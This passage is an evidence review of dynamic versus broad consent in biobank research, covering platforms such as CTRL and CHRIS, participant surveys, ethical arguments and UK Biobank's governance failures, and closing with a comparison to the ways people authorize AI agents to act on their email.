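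These measures would also miss the habitual agreement that Ploug and Holm fear. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* finds their worry reasonable, given how people click through the privacy terms of websites and apps. Someone who agrees without reading completes every step and never complains, so she would look like a satisfied user in CTRL's records. Some inattention was visible on CTRL's opening page, which has a video lasting 2 minutes and 57 seconds. One group spent an average of 2 minutes and 30 seconds on that page, and the other spent 1 minute and 57 seconds. Haas and colleagues take this to mean that most users didn't watch to the end. Fatigue can't be the cause on a first visit, but repeated requests are unlikely to improve people's attention.

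Fatigue does appear when researchers ask a lot of the same people. *Kuchoka* measured research fatigue in Mosoriot, a Kenyan community that researchers study often, and found it was more common there than the 42% an earlier study reported among people who inject drugs and take part in HIV research. Fatigue was greater among men, older people, and those with more education and an income. The paper suggests that researchers may approach these groups more often because they seem reliable or available. A request to join a study is more demanding than a request to review a setting, so the rate can't be applied to consent platforms. But the finding does show that the number of requests matters, and CTRL made almost none.

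Defenders of dynamic consent reply that a good platform needn't make many requests. Teare and colleagues say early critics were mistaken to assume that participants would have to consent again for every project, however trivial. They say a platform can group minor preferences together for a quick answer and insist on careful thought only for serious decisions, such as having one's genome sequenced. They contrast this with cookie notices, which overwhelm people because every website has its own. Mascalzoni and colleagues likewise say that CHRIS lets people choose how and how often it contacts them, and that the feared overload hasn't appeared in ten years. That is a reasonable defense of CHRIS, but the study didn't measure fatigue either. CHRIS also avoids the problem partly by asking participants to decide very little after enrollment. A platform that asked for a decision on every new study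 would test the critics' fear much more directly, but none has yet published results from doing so over a period of years.

The complaints that researchers did record were mostly about tasks other than using the consent controls. In RUDY Japan, patients on the steering committee objected to the time it took to register and the number of questionnaires. Of the 58 people who applied, 35 had not completed registration by April 2020. Japanese ethics rules required a handwritten signature, so applicants had to download a form, sign it, and post or scan it. The team began enclosing a return envelope, but said it couldn't cut the questionnaires without harming the research. In ATHENA's pilot, 3 of 17 survey respondents thought the consent process took too long, even though it involved only two choices.

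### Were users any better off?

Low use would matter less if having the controls still benefited people, for example by increasing their trust in the researchers. To look for such effects, the CTRL team surveyed everyone in the heart study at the start and again 1, 6, 12 and 24 months after the test results. CTRL users and non-users did not differ significantly at any point in their satisfaction with the research, regret about taking part, trust in researchers, or understanding of genomic testing.

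The sample was too small for that to be conclusive. Even if every participant had completed every survey, comparing groups of about 90 and 450 could reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for a web page that most people saw once. But few completed the surveys, and Haas and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use CTRL. Even with a larger sample, if users had trusted researchers more, that might have been why they signed up rather than a result of using it.

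CHRIS can't fill this gap because it has no comparison group. Its 67% return rate after a decade is respectable, but nobody knows what the rate would have been with a paper form and a newsletter. The field needs a trial that randomly assigns participants to a dynamic consent platform or to broad consent and follows both groups for years.

### The people who aren't online

Critics also fear that consent platforms will shut out people with little access to computers or little skill with them, a problem known as the digital divide. Haas and colleagues found no significant difference in age or education between those who registered for CTRL and those who didn't. In the second round, 39 of the 56 people who registered were men, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They had no reliable data on ethnicity.

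The result on education depends on what counts as higher education. The analysis included trade and vocational certificates as well as university degrees. In the published figures, 41 of the 79 registered users who reported their education (52%) had a university degree, as did 22 of the 43 people who actively declined (51%), but only 109 of the 287 who did neither (38%). This comparison was made after the fact and the groups are small, so it only hints that graduates were more likely to make a decision about CTRL, whether to register or decline.

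Comparisons like these also leave out people who never joined the study. Everyone in the heart study had already agreed to genomic research, and most could be reached by email. In Mackenzie's Mission, 40% of those who answered the optional questions had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 32% nationally. Haas and colleagues say they couldn't examine whether a lack of technical skill was a barrier, because nearly all participants had ample skill.

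CHRIS faced the problem more directly, since it invited every adult in a rural valley. Only 60% of South Tyroleans used the internet in 2010. By 2018, 79% did, but older people still used it less. The study therefore kept its printed materials and telephone option, and had assistants at the center help people with the online form. Some people prefer paper even when they can use a website. In RUDY Japan, which people join online, 5 of 17 participants asked to receive study news by letter, and none wanted a phone call.

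### What it costs the staff

The clearest figure for staff time comes from CHRIS, which introduced a film about six months into the study. The film saved assistants about 15 minutes per participant, or more than 3,000 hours over some 13,000 participants. The assistants also thought that participants understood the study better, because they asked fewer and more specific questions. But the saving came from the film, which a study with paper forms could also show.

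An online platform saves more time when a study has to contact participants again. In 2020, CHRIS set up a new COVID-19 study and contacted more than 4,000 people in a short time, with an entirely online consent process. Doing this on paper would have taken far longer.

Dynamic consent also makes work for the staff who run it. RUDY Japan took two years to prepare, even though Oxford supplied the software. The team had to translate it, adapt it to Japanese addresses and consent rules, and eventually build its own version. CTRL's staff followed up with the nine people who had registered but left every answer on "not sure". ATHENA's good login rate depended on telephone calls, and Xiong and colleagues expect some human help will always be necessary. None of these evaluations gives a cost per participant.

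Haas and colleagues ask how much money should go into platforms that people rarely use. They would offer broad consent and dynamic consent side by side, so that only participants who want the controls need to deal with them. The study would still have to build the platform and staff it for the few who return to it.

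## What do participants say they want from consent over time?

Few participants change their settings, yet many may answer differently when researchers ask them the same question again. In a study published in 2020, Pacyna and colleagues interviewed donors to an American biobank who had said at enrollment whether their next of kin could have access to their samples after they died. *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, a systematic review, reports that 40% of the donors gave a different answer in the later interview.

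In CHRIS, the South Tyrolean study, the closest question is what should happen to participants' data and samples after death or incapacity. Only eight of the 13,393 participants changed their answer over seven years. The two studies' questions and participants differ, but the gap between their results is so wide that the method probably explains part of it. Pacyna and colleagues contacted donors and asked them, whereas CHRIS left participants to come back on their own.

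Someone without a firm view may answer the same question differently each time, so a different answer doesn't always mean a change of mind. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* describes a survey in which patients chose between giving permission once, giving it for every new study, and picking the types of study they would allow. Of the 45 patients who took the survey twice, 20 changed their answer, but the share choosing one-time consent rose only from 67% to 72%. If the patients had all learned something new, most would probably have switched in the same direction. Their changes nearly cancelled out, which suggests that many had no settled preference, although some may have changed their minds for opposite reasons.

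A platform needs to give people whose views have changed an easy way to update their answers, and give people who never had a firm view a better explanation before they answer.

### Trying out a platform in Britain

In early 2013, Teare, Morrison and colleagues asked 32 donors from three British biobanks what they thought of a dynamic consent platform (*Towards ‘Engagement 2.0’*, 2015). Some had a joint or muscle disease, some had cancer, and others were healthy volunteers. Most took part in focus groups, and three who couldn't make the date were interviewed. The donors talked about how they had come to donate, then spent about 20 minutes with a working mock-up of the platform on a tablet.

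Many participants remembered little about their original consent. For several, the invitation to the focus group was the first reminder that they belonged to a biobank. Those who had been patients had often signed around the time of surgery, when they had more pressing worries. They liked the idea of checking their answers later, in a calmer moment.

None of the participants wanted or expected to withdraw. Some thought of consent as a promise they ought to keep, while others said they felt more confident because they could leave. One participant didn't expect anyone to use the option, but thought biobanks should offer it anyway so that donors don't feel like "tools being used".

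The donors were also eager to know what researchers had used their samples for and whether this had helped answer a question. Teare and colleagues were particularly struck by this interest in communication, which they distinguish from interest in detailed consent choices. A few donors did want more detailed choices, and one had hoped to treat academic and commercial research differently.

The biobanks sent 650 letters to recruit these 32 people, so the group probably leaned towards those who already cared about research. Two of the researchers, Kaye and Whitley, had also helped develop the idea of dynamic consent. Both facts would tend to make the platform look more popular than it would be among donors generally. But they don't easily explain why news appealed to people so much, since the platform also offered choices.

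In *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, Wallace and Miola (2021) did not find the enthusiasm for dynamic consent they had expected. They worked with EXCEED, a cohort study that was considering adding a dynamic consent platform. Its more than 10,000 participants, from in and around Leicester, had joined under broad consent. In June 2019, Wallace and Miola held three focus groups and one interview (a fourth group that only one person attended) with members of EXCEED's participant engagement group.

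The participants liked most of the features. They wanted to update their address, reread what they had agreed to, pause contact, and choose how completely to withdraw. One man suggested a delay before a withdrawal took effect, because someone might withdraw during a bad spell and reconsider a few days later. But they wanted to be able to ignore the platform, and they generally felt it should contact them no more than two or three times a year.

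Nobody pressed for EXCEED to build it. One man was happy to leave the decisions to the researchers, provided he could take that permission back. He said he had no way of knowing which drug companies were benign. Participants had given their consent, he said, and it was up to the researchers "to do the hard thinking". He trusted the university now, but worried that in five or ten years it might come under different political pressure, and he would stay in the study only until he lost faith in it.

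Wallace and Miola conclude that adding a platform to a trusted, long-running study could do more harm than good, because a security failure would damage participants' trust. They suspect that patients with rare diseases would be keener on one, and that a platform works better when a study has it from the start. Their participants were all committed supporters of EXCEED, so people with doubts about the study were barely represented.

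### Peace of mind in South Tyrol and Queensland

CHRIS had a platform from the start and surveyed participants about it in 2014. CHRIS Portal's *Dynamic consent survey (CHRIS baseline)* lists seven statements from the questionnaire, which participants filled in at the study center between late July and mid-October. Two of them were "Being able to choose between several options ensures that my will is respected" and "Being able to change the consent granted gives me peace of mind." A third said the same about receiving regular information. Mascalzoni and colleagues report that participants strongly endorsed the study and valued all three features.

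The survey can't rank these features, because participants judged each one separately. Most of the statements were favorable to the study, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. Participants also answered during their visit to the center, before they had much reason to reconsider anything. Still, the words "peace of mind" suggest that the controls could benefit even people who never use them, since someone may worry less about signing a 30-year agreement if she knows she can change her answers.

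Xiong and colleagues describe hour-long interviews that the ATHENA team in Queensland held before building the program. The team chose 13 people for their range of ages, jobs and backgrounds, and all of them liked the idea of dynamic consent. They wanted to control the sharing of data that could identify them, update their preferences in real time and decide how often researchers contacted them.

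However, when the interviewers asked participants what would make them sign up, the strongest motive was evidence that taking part would help the wider community. Participants also wanted to hear the results, and several complained that earlier trials had never shared theirs. Most said that a recommendation from their family doctor would matter a great deal.

The designers combined the interviewees' opinions into six imaginary users. One is a 70-year-old retiree who would share everything but wants to know how researchers use the data. Another is a 50-year-old tradesman who wants as little contact as possible, and only by email. A third, a 32-year-old product developer, wants to give consent for "absolutely every study". These composites don't show how common each view is, but a single level of contact wouldn't suit all three.

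After the pilot, 17 users completed a survey. Twelve liked being able to make consent choices, and the same number felt positive about being able to ask the researchers questions and give them feedback. The users had made only two choices, and 13 of them thought that number was just right.

Finer choices may also do little to change people's willingness to share data. MedTech Spectrum's *Study examines granular consent for cardiac health data sharing* reports a comparison of single-step and multi-step consent screens with seven heart patients. The more detailed controls made no significant difference to the patients' willingness to share data, though a study this small could only have detected a very large effect. The patients did want to know more about how AI systems would process their data.

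### Leaving the decisions to the biobank

The strongest evidence that participants don't want to make each decision comes from UK Biobank, which recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to let researchers use their medical records. Years later, UK Biobank wanted to study tissue that hospitals had kept from participants' biopsies and operations, and asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether the original consent covered this. In UK Biobank's own survey, about half of respondents hadn't realized that their medical records might include tissue. The regulator replied that participants might be surprised by this use and that new consent might be necessary.

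For *The research relationship* (2025), Thompson, Lyle and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 participants in England, Scotland and Wales between November 2022 and August 2023. Many hadn't known about the tissue, and some had forgotten that they had given access to their records. Even so, they supported the research and didn't want UK Biobank to ask them again.

They reasoned that contacting everyone would waste money and slow down research, and that people might leave the study because the requests were a nuisance, even if they had no objection to the research. One participant predicted that if UK Biobank asked every time, people would "get bored and just go yeah it's OK". Participants also thought UK Biobank was better qualified than they were to judge research, and one said to "leave it up to them, it's their job".

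Their trust was conditional. One participant was happy to allow access as long as an ethics committee reviewed each purpose, because "things evolve" and blind trust wouldn't be enough. Others mentioned the regular reminders that they could withdraw, the news about discoveries, and not having noticed any scandal. Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants see consent as the "opening act" of a relationship that the biobank maintains through communication. The researchers would rather spend money on that relationship than on more elaborate forms of consent, though they accept that some new kinds of research may still require a fresh agreement.

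The study has a selection problem that more focus groups of UK Biobank participants wouldn't solve. Everyone in UK Biobank had already accepted broad consent, so the study missed anyone who found it unacceptable in 2006. Thompson and colleagues also think their volunteers were probably among the more engaged participants. Several of the researchers had ties to UK Biobank, including two employees and a former chair of its ethics committee, and a staff member attended every group to answer questions afterwards. This doesn't invalidate the participants' reasons, but people may have been slower to criticize the biobank in front of its staff.

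The UK Biobank participants also objected mostly to repeated requests for consent, which dynamic consent doesn't require. The CHRIS arrangement is close to what they described, but adds a few settings. Thompson and colleagues reject dynamic consent because they see it as a way of giving people more control, but their findings are much stronger evidence against study-specific consent.

Across these studies, most participants wanted to stay informed and to be able to leave, and fewer wanted to decide about each project. This preference is reasonable, because judging a research proposal takes knowledge that most participants don't have, while anyone can notice when researchers stop explaining their work or start working with a company they dislike. Regular updates and the option to leave let people rely on experts' judgment without trusting them unconditionally. Survivors of cardiac arrest in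 a European interview study, also covered by the systematic review, took a similar view. Most found broad consent appropriate, and some said that further contact would burden them and, after their death, their families.

### People who want to be asked every time

The pattern is weaker outside groups of committed participants. *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks* reports a national survey about a hypothetical biobank. In it, 39% of respondents wanted to consent to each new project, 18% wanted to consent once, and 29% said it would depend on the project. Those who wanted to be asked each time were also somewhat less willing to donate. That fits the idea that people who distrust a biobank want more control over it, and such people are less likely to be included in a study of biobank members.

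*It's my blood* reports that 99 of 200 research participants in South Africa wanted researchers to contact them each time they reused a sample, even after interviewers explained in detail that an ethics committee could give permission instead. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of earlier studies, found sharply different results across them. In one study, 30% of 279 participants wanted to hear about any new research on their material, while in another, 86% were content for a regional ethics committee to decide.

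| Who answered | Number | Wanted a request for every new study |
|---|---|---|
| Research participants in South Africa | 200 | 50% |
| Swiss public, about a hypothetical biobank | 5,086 | 39% |
| Research participants in an earlier study | 279 | 30% |
| Cancer patients, first survey | 89 | 10% |

Participants' answers differ partly because the studies offered them different options. The cancer patients had a middle option that let them pick the types of study they would allow, and 30% chose it. The South African participants chose between deciding each time and leaving the decision to a committee. None of these questions offered the combination that people in the British studies seemed to like, which was one broad agreement with regular news and the right to change their choices. Some Swiss respondents who wanted a request for each project might have accepted being told about each one instead.

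That explanation is less convincing for people who doubt that the institution will act in their interest. *Partnering with First Nations in Northern British Columbia Canada to Reduce Inequity* reports discussions about a proposed biobank for Indigenous communities. Some participants wanted to give consent for every study, and one said that consenting once doesn't make the samples "a free for all". Others preferred to choose types of study at the start. Participants also discussed letting a governing body of First Nations people decide on access, provided it was representative, deliberative and transparent. So even people who wanted strong control didn't necessarily want to exercise it alone, but they cared about who would decide for them.

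### Wanting a control and using it

None of these studies can show how people would behave on a real platform. Teare and colleagues cite work by Johnsson and colleagues, who compared people's stated willingness to share data and tissue with actual participation in research. Surveys overestimated participation in some cases and underestimated it in others, so researchers can't correct the error just by lowering the survey estimates.

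It is also uncertain whether people who want consent controls will use them. The donors in the 2015 study liked the idea of logging in to check their answers, and the ATHENA interviewees wanted to update theirs in real time, but participants on working platforms have rarely done either. The people interviewed may have sincerely wanted these options without expecting to use them. But a designer who used the interviews to predict use would expect far more visits than these platforms receive.

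Interviews also tend to take place when nothing has gone wrong. In the 2015 study, participants thought that withdrawing was for other people, such as those with religious or cultural objections. The UK Biobank participants likewise talked about the risks mostly as risks to others. The man in the EXCEED study who worried about the next ten years was an exception. People who can't imagine needing a control can't easily predict how they would use it after a data breach or a scandal, and they may underestimate how much they would want it then.

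## Is control over each use the right aim?

Participants' preferences don't settle what a biobank owes them, because people can be content with unfair treatment or want control that nobody owes them. Ethicists have argued for more than a decade about whether respecting participants means giving them a say over each use of their data, or whether it is enough to give them one honest choice at the start and then have others look after the data on their behalf.

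### The case for a continuing say

Kaye and colleagues argue for dynamic consent roughly like this:

1. People should decide, on the basis of good information, whether to give their samples and data to research.
2. Biobank research is open-ended, so nobody can give them that information on the day they sign.
3. Online platforms can inform and consult people for as long as the research lasts.
4. Biobanks should therefore keep involving them as "active, interested and valued research participants".

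Their second argument is about trust. Teare and colleagues say that dynamic consent reduces the risk of research going on without the donors' knowledge. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol collected psychiatric histories, details of alcohol and drug use, and family trees, and Mascalzoni and colleagues thought that such sensitive material obliged them to tell participants as much as possible about later uses. They add, in what they call a "utilitaristic" spirit, that people who trust a study are more likely to stay in it.

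The argument from trust is mostly a prediction, and nobody has run the trial that would test it. The numbered argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Online platforms make it possible to keep consulting people, but that doesn't show that a biobank wrongs them by not doing so.

### Is it wrong to let people be passive?

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) defended broad consent in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*. They thought passive participation was acceptable under good oversight and expected dynamic consent to do harm. In a passage that Teare and colleagues quote, they predict that people would have to consent again for every project, and more often for trivial reasons than for essential ones. Some would feel they didn't know enough to answer and might not take part at all.

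Frequent requests could also shift responsibility onto the wrong people. A participant might approve forty projects a year without reading about them. If one turns out to be badly designed, the biobank can point to her approval as though she had judged the project and accepted it, even though an ethics committee was far better placed to see the problem.

Defenders of dynamic consent usually reply that a platform needn't ask about every project. This answers the worry about trivial requests well, but it concedes part of the critics' point. Someone who joins CHRIS and never logs in again is as passive as any participant under broad consent, and defenders don't think CHRIS wrongs her. The two sides still disagree about whether she needed the option of being active.

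### Who decides what the choices are?

In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) accept that technology and money could solve most of the practical problems with dynamic consent. They object to its assumption that participants should control the shape of their involvement at all.

Sheehan and colleagues use the example of asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant. You haven't agreed to any particular dish, but your choice to delegate is still valid. You need to know how your friend will choose, what your friend cares about, and what the choice is meant to achieve. Broad consent delegates decisions to a biobank's governance in the same way. Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only consent to something specific can be properly informed. The principal of an AI agent could usefully ask the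 same questions, since they also hand over decisions without knowing what those decisions will be.

They then note that dynamic consent platforms let people choose broad consent. The designers must therefore find broad consent acceptable, and need some other reason to give participants the controls. They use three comparisons to argue that the designers have no such reason. A sandwich shop lets customers pick their fillings because customers know best what they want for lunch. An airline lets people decide whether to fly, but passengers can't change the destination once the plane is moving. An overseas aid program depends on volunteers who keep their commitments, so the organizers design it and people decide whether to join.

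Sheehan and colleagues think research is most like the aid program. Future patients depend on research, and it can suffer when participants change their preferences midway. Researchers and a governance body that includes patients and the public should therefore design the offer. Participants can accept or refuse it, and withdraw on terms set in advance.

The comparisons are less helpful than they look. An airline passenger knows where the plane is going, but a biobank participant doesn't know what research will follow. Sheehan and colleagues also compare joining a study to getting married, because both are commitments to an uncertain future, but spouses normally have a say in what happens after the wedding.

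Mascalzoni and colleagues, of the CHRIS team, reply that the whole objection rests on a misconception, because participants make their choices within clear boundaries set by strong governance. Sheehan and colleagues could accept this, since they don't rule out processes that offer more choice, as long as the researchers have the authority to decide what to offer. So the two groups mostly agree about who should be in charge, but disagree about whether those people should offer the settings.

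Whether control over each use is the right aim depends partly on how much the settings damage the research. In CHRIS, hardly anyone refused to share data, but the choices about death and incapacity do more damage. For those cases, 653 people (4.9%) wanted the study to destroy their data and samples, and another 1,161 (8.7%) wanted them anonymized. These losses will grow as the participants age, and they will come from the older and sicker people whom a study of age-related disease most needs. Still, a research group could reasonably decide to accept them.

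### Telling people more without asking again

In *Medical research with human samples and health data*, a 2024 post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, the German ethicists Bruns and Winkler ask whether critics of broad consent think people lack information or lack control. They use "dynamic consent" to mean a system that asks for permission study by study, which is narrower than the definition used by CHRIS.

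One objection to broad consent is that it can never be informed enough to count as consent. In the longer paper behind the post, Bruns and Winkler argue that, if this were true, a biobank would have to turn down people who want to give broad consent. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent and study-specific consent was the least accepted model. Requiring people who prefer broad consent to decide about each study would go against their wishes.

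If participants lack information, a biobank can inform them without asking for consent more often. Suppose it uses two women's samples in the same twelve studies. It asks the first woman to approve each study, and it sends the second a description of each one and reminds her that she can leave. Both women have the same information. Bruns and Winkler conclude that broad consent with continuing information is enough, and that a consent platform would be a good way to provide that information.

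Giving people more information may not help them understand more. Bruns and Winkler cite research in which clinical trial participants often couldn't say what the trial was for or what its risks were, even though they had been told. A platform that publishes everything may make the important facts harder to find.

This answers the complaint about information, but the second woman can still complain about control. If she dislikes one of the twelve studies, she can only put up with it or leave the biobank.

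### When Melvin presses "Reject"

Bruns and Winkler accept that some people have good reasons to limit the use of their data. A member of a minority that has suffered genetic discrimination might allow research only for narrow purposes, and someone else might want to support work on rare diseases. Study-by-study consent would let both act on these preferences, which Bruns and Winkler consider valuable.

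But Bruns and Winkler don't think more choice necessarily makes people more autonomous. They imagine a man called Melvin, who lets one study use his genetic data and refuses another. Perhaps he decided on a whim, or pressed the wrong button. Perhaps he was unconsciously biased against the second study because a woman led it, while a man led the first. The system would treat all these refusals like a carefully considered one. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that respecting autonomy means respecting choices that reflect some self-government, and that nobody has a duty to reserve Melvin's data for male scientists.

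They have two further doubts about what control can achieve. Most platforms serve a single biobank or program, so participants would often be choosing between studies that differ only in small details. Consent also can't achieve some of the aims that people bring to these choices. For example, a woman who thinks medicine neglects women's health wants research as a whole to change, and she can't bring that about by restricting the use of her own blood sample.

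The example of Melvin also counts against a right to withdraw, though, and Bruns and Winkler let participants withdraw from a biobank at any time. Melvin could withdraw because he has discovered that a woman runs the biobank. If it must honor a prejudiced decision to take out all his data, it is hard to see why a prejudiced decision to take out some of it is so much worse. Bruns and Winkler admit that O'Neill's criticism applies to informed consent in general.

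Their best response would be that letting someone leave is different from building a tool for every preference he might have. That seems right. CTRL, the Australian platform, has no question about the sex of the lead scientist, so Melvin couldn't act on his bias there without refusing a whole type of organization or research. This suggests offering people choices among well-chosen categories, which would let them act on most good reasons and stop them from acting on many bad ones, though somebody would still have to choose the categories.

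### Broad consent made deep

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, doubt that categories can capture what participants mean to allow. They describe a woman who consents to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes important in cancer research. The biobank recorded her consent but not her assumption, so it involves her in something she finds wrong. They also think that common categories such as "public" and "private" no longer match how research works, because so many projects are partnerships.

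Their own proposal starts from the two main dangers to participants, that private information gets out and that researchers use the samples for something the donor objects to. The chance of a leak depends mainly on the biobank's security and sharing rules, which are much the same for every project, so a consent form about one heart study would tell people little about the main risk they are taking.

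Mikkelsen and colleagues derive three tests from this. People need to know the real risks when they join. They need a chance to judge whether the research fits their values. And they need protection for as long as they take part, including a right to withdraw that they remember they have. Ordinary broad consent passes the first test and does badly on the other two, because people forget and research changes. Mikkelsen and colleagues would "deepen" it in two ways:

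- **A check on scope.** Before each new study, reviewers decide whether it falls within what participants agreed to, separately from any other ethical review. To make this possible, the consent form states the biobank's core values and the kinds of research it excludes.
- **Regular news.** The biobank writes to everyone at fixed intervals, such as once a year, about finished studies, newly approved ones and future plans. The consent form makes this a condition, so a biobank that stops writing no longer has valid consent.

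The second requirement is stricter than anything in most dynamic consent platforms. It makes the institution responsible for maintaining consent, whereas a settings page relies on participants to come back. Mikkelsen and colleagues expect the letters to cause less fatigue than repeated requests would, because participants could ignore them. They wouldn't let people choose to receive much less news, because someone who hears almost nothing may forget that she is taking part.

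They acknowledge that a clearly stated scope will rule out some worthwhile research that nobody foresaw, and that reviewers will sometimes approve a study that a particular participant would have refused. They accept the second risk because only study-specific consent protects people better from it, and they think study-specific consent has other, worse problems.

Deep broad consent is very close to what CHRIS does. The main difference is that CHRIS participants who are unhappy about sharing have an option besides leaving.

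### What happened at UK Biobank

Almost every defense of broad consent includes a condition such as "under good governance." UK Biobank has long been one of the main examples of broad consent. Barn (2025) argues in *Consent and its discontents* that the biobank has allowed uses that its half a million participants never agreed to.

Barn's argument depends on how UK Biobank described the research. People consent to something as it is described to them, so their consent doesn't cover things the description left out. UK Biobank's consent form mentioned preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and promoting health, and its leaflets said that companies might use the data to look for new treatments. Participants could ask questions, but they would have had to think of the other uses themselves. UK Biobank later approved projects by insurers and by DNA ancestry companies, including 23andMe.

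Insurance is Barn's strongest case. The leaflet promised that insurance companies wouldn't receive any individual's information, samples or test results. UK Biobank meant that insurers wouldn't get data that identified a person, but people apparently took it to mean that insurers would get nothing. Respondents to an early consultation had raised insurance research as a concern, and the public protested when the press reported the projects in 2023. UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health research in the public interest by all kinds of organizations, and that this includes research to measure disease risk more accurately. Barn answers that insurers could use such research to charge some people more or turn them away.

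Barn's other main case is embryo screening. A researcher who got access to data in 2015 to study traits including height and cognitive ability later co-founded an American company that screens embryos for genetic risks. The company says it won't screen for intelligence. Another approved user, Heliospect Genomics, reportedly claimed that its methods could add more than six IQ points. Barn concedes that such later uses are hard to foresee when someone applies for data, so stricter ethical review might not catch them.

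This evidence has limits. Barn infers from the documents what participants understood, without asking them. The focus groups of UK Biobank members described earlier were relaxed about a use they hadn't known of, but that use was research on stored tissue, which few people find sinister. The charge is also ethical rather than legal, because UK Biobank's legal basis for processing the data is the public interest and its own legitimate interests, not consent.

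More control would have helped in some of these cases. A setting that excluded companies, or insurers in particular, would have let people refuse the insurance projects and stay in the study. More control would have done much less about embryo screening, because a participant reading about the 2015 project would have seen a study of how genes influence complex traits. Barn doesn't propose dynamic consent. The remedies in *Consent and its discontents* are tighter limits on access and a personal message telling every participant about the controversial uses.

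Barn also criticizes the oversight itself. An in-house committee has replaced the independent Ethics and Governance Council that used to oversee UK Biobank. People involved with the biobank have described its access policy as "relatively permissive". Each project needs the biobank's permission but not its own ethics approval. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, the biobank grants access under one general approval from 2021.

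In 2024, after *The Guardian* reported that a "race science" group claimed to have obtained UK Biobank's data, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* said it was confident its access procedures were working. In April 2026, UK Biobank found its data for sale on Chinese shopping sites. *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026) described three listings, at least one of which seemed to cover all 500,000 participants. The data didn't include names or contact details, and the site's owner believed nobody had bought the data. The sellers' data came from research institutions with approved access.

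The review that followed found that UK Biobank (2026) "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data. UK Biobank apologized and banned those responsible, and BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that it accepted all nine of the review's recommendations. BioNews calls the reviewing committee independent, but UK Biobank says that five of the six members were its trustees or sat on its Information Governance Committee. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, the campaign group medConfidential objects that the review left out more than 500 other incidents in which participants' data ended up online. UK Biobank says that researchers added data to online repositories unintentionally, and it plans to have automated checks in place around the end of 2026. Caixin's November report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) says the biobank will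 reopen in phases and vet researchers and their institutions more closely.

Leaving names out of the data may not protect people much. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says *The Guardian* showed that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in leaked data.

No consent setting would have stopped an approved researcher from copying files and selling them, so the sale is a reason for better security and closer monitoring. Inoue (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, arguing that approval before access isn't enough and that governance has to continue afterwards, with audit logs and institutions accountable for what happens to the data.

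But the sale does weaken the claim that participants can safely leave everything to the institution. Anyone who delegates needs to find out when the delegate has done badly, and needs some response short of withdrawing entirely. Biobank participants therefore need honest news and the ability to narrow their permission, but they don't need to approve every study.

### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

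Several of these disputes mix a factual question with a moral one:

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is good governance enough? | How often researchers misuse data, and how quickly the biobank notices | How much risk people should accept on someone else's judgment |
| Do individual choices harm research? | How many people refuse, and whether their absence distorts results | How much distortion is a fair price for choice |
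| Did UK Biobank's participants agree to insurance research? | What they thought the leaflet meant | Whether pricing risk more precisely serves the public |
| Should Melvin's refusal count? | How often people refuse by accident or out of prejudice | Whether a refusal needs a good reason |

Some positions don't depend on evidence. Sheehan and colleagues would still say that participants have no authority over the design of research, even if a dynamic consent platform cost nothing and never tired anyone. Someone who believes her genome is hers to control would still feel wronged by a study she objects to, even if it harmed nobody and a careful committee had approved it. A biobank can partly respect both views by letting a committee decide what research to allow and letting participants keep their data out of the uses people most often disagree about, such as commercial ones.

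## How do people authorize AI agents today?

Biobank participants give permission through a form or a platform, but people authorize AI agents piece by piece, when they connect an account, answer a prompt, choose a setting or type a request. For example, a man's agent might draft a reply to the lawyer handling his late mother's estate, accepting a date for the sale of her house. Whether anyone checks the reply before it goes out depends on how he authorized the agent.

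### Six ways to authorize one email

The man gave his first permission when he connected his mailbox. Services usually handle this step through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account with another service without learning the password. He signed in to his email provider and approved a request to read and send his mail. The provider then issued an access token, which the agent presents each time it uses the mailbox. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that the token expresses his consent, how long it lasts, and its scope, or the kinds of access it covers.

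When the agent sends the reply, the provider checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail. The token passes both checks, so the reply goes out, just as a note to the dentist would. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once the provider issues it, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Tokens are also awkward when one agent hands part of a job to another, because each handover may need its own token.

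Per-action approval adds a check in the agent's own software. Before the reply goes out, the man sees a prompt to allow or refuse it, and he may notice that the date is wrong. As with study-specific consent, he can see exactly what he is agreeing to. But he has to be there to answer, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

Many permission prompts offer to save the user's answer, either until the end of the session (one continuous piece of work) or indefinitely. Suppose a user approves an agent's email to his dentist and chooses not to be asked again. If the software treats this as permission to send any email, the agent will later send a reply to his lawyer without showing it to him first.

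He could also have set a standing rule, which governs a whole class of actions in advance. He might let the agent search his mail, require it to ask before sending anything, and never let it delete. It would then have asked before sending the reply. A standing rule can cover as much as a remembered approval, but he sets it while thinking about the whole class. Its value depends on how the software divides actions into classes. If the only class is "send email", he can't set different rules for emails to the lawyer and the dentist.

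With automated review, a second AI model checks the agent's reply in the user's place. If the user told the agent to answer routine messages, the second model has to decide whether agreeing to sell a house is routine. If it blocks the reply, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

The last option is to have no check. The agent sends whatever it has written, though the token still limits it to the accounts he connected.

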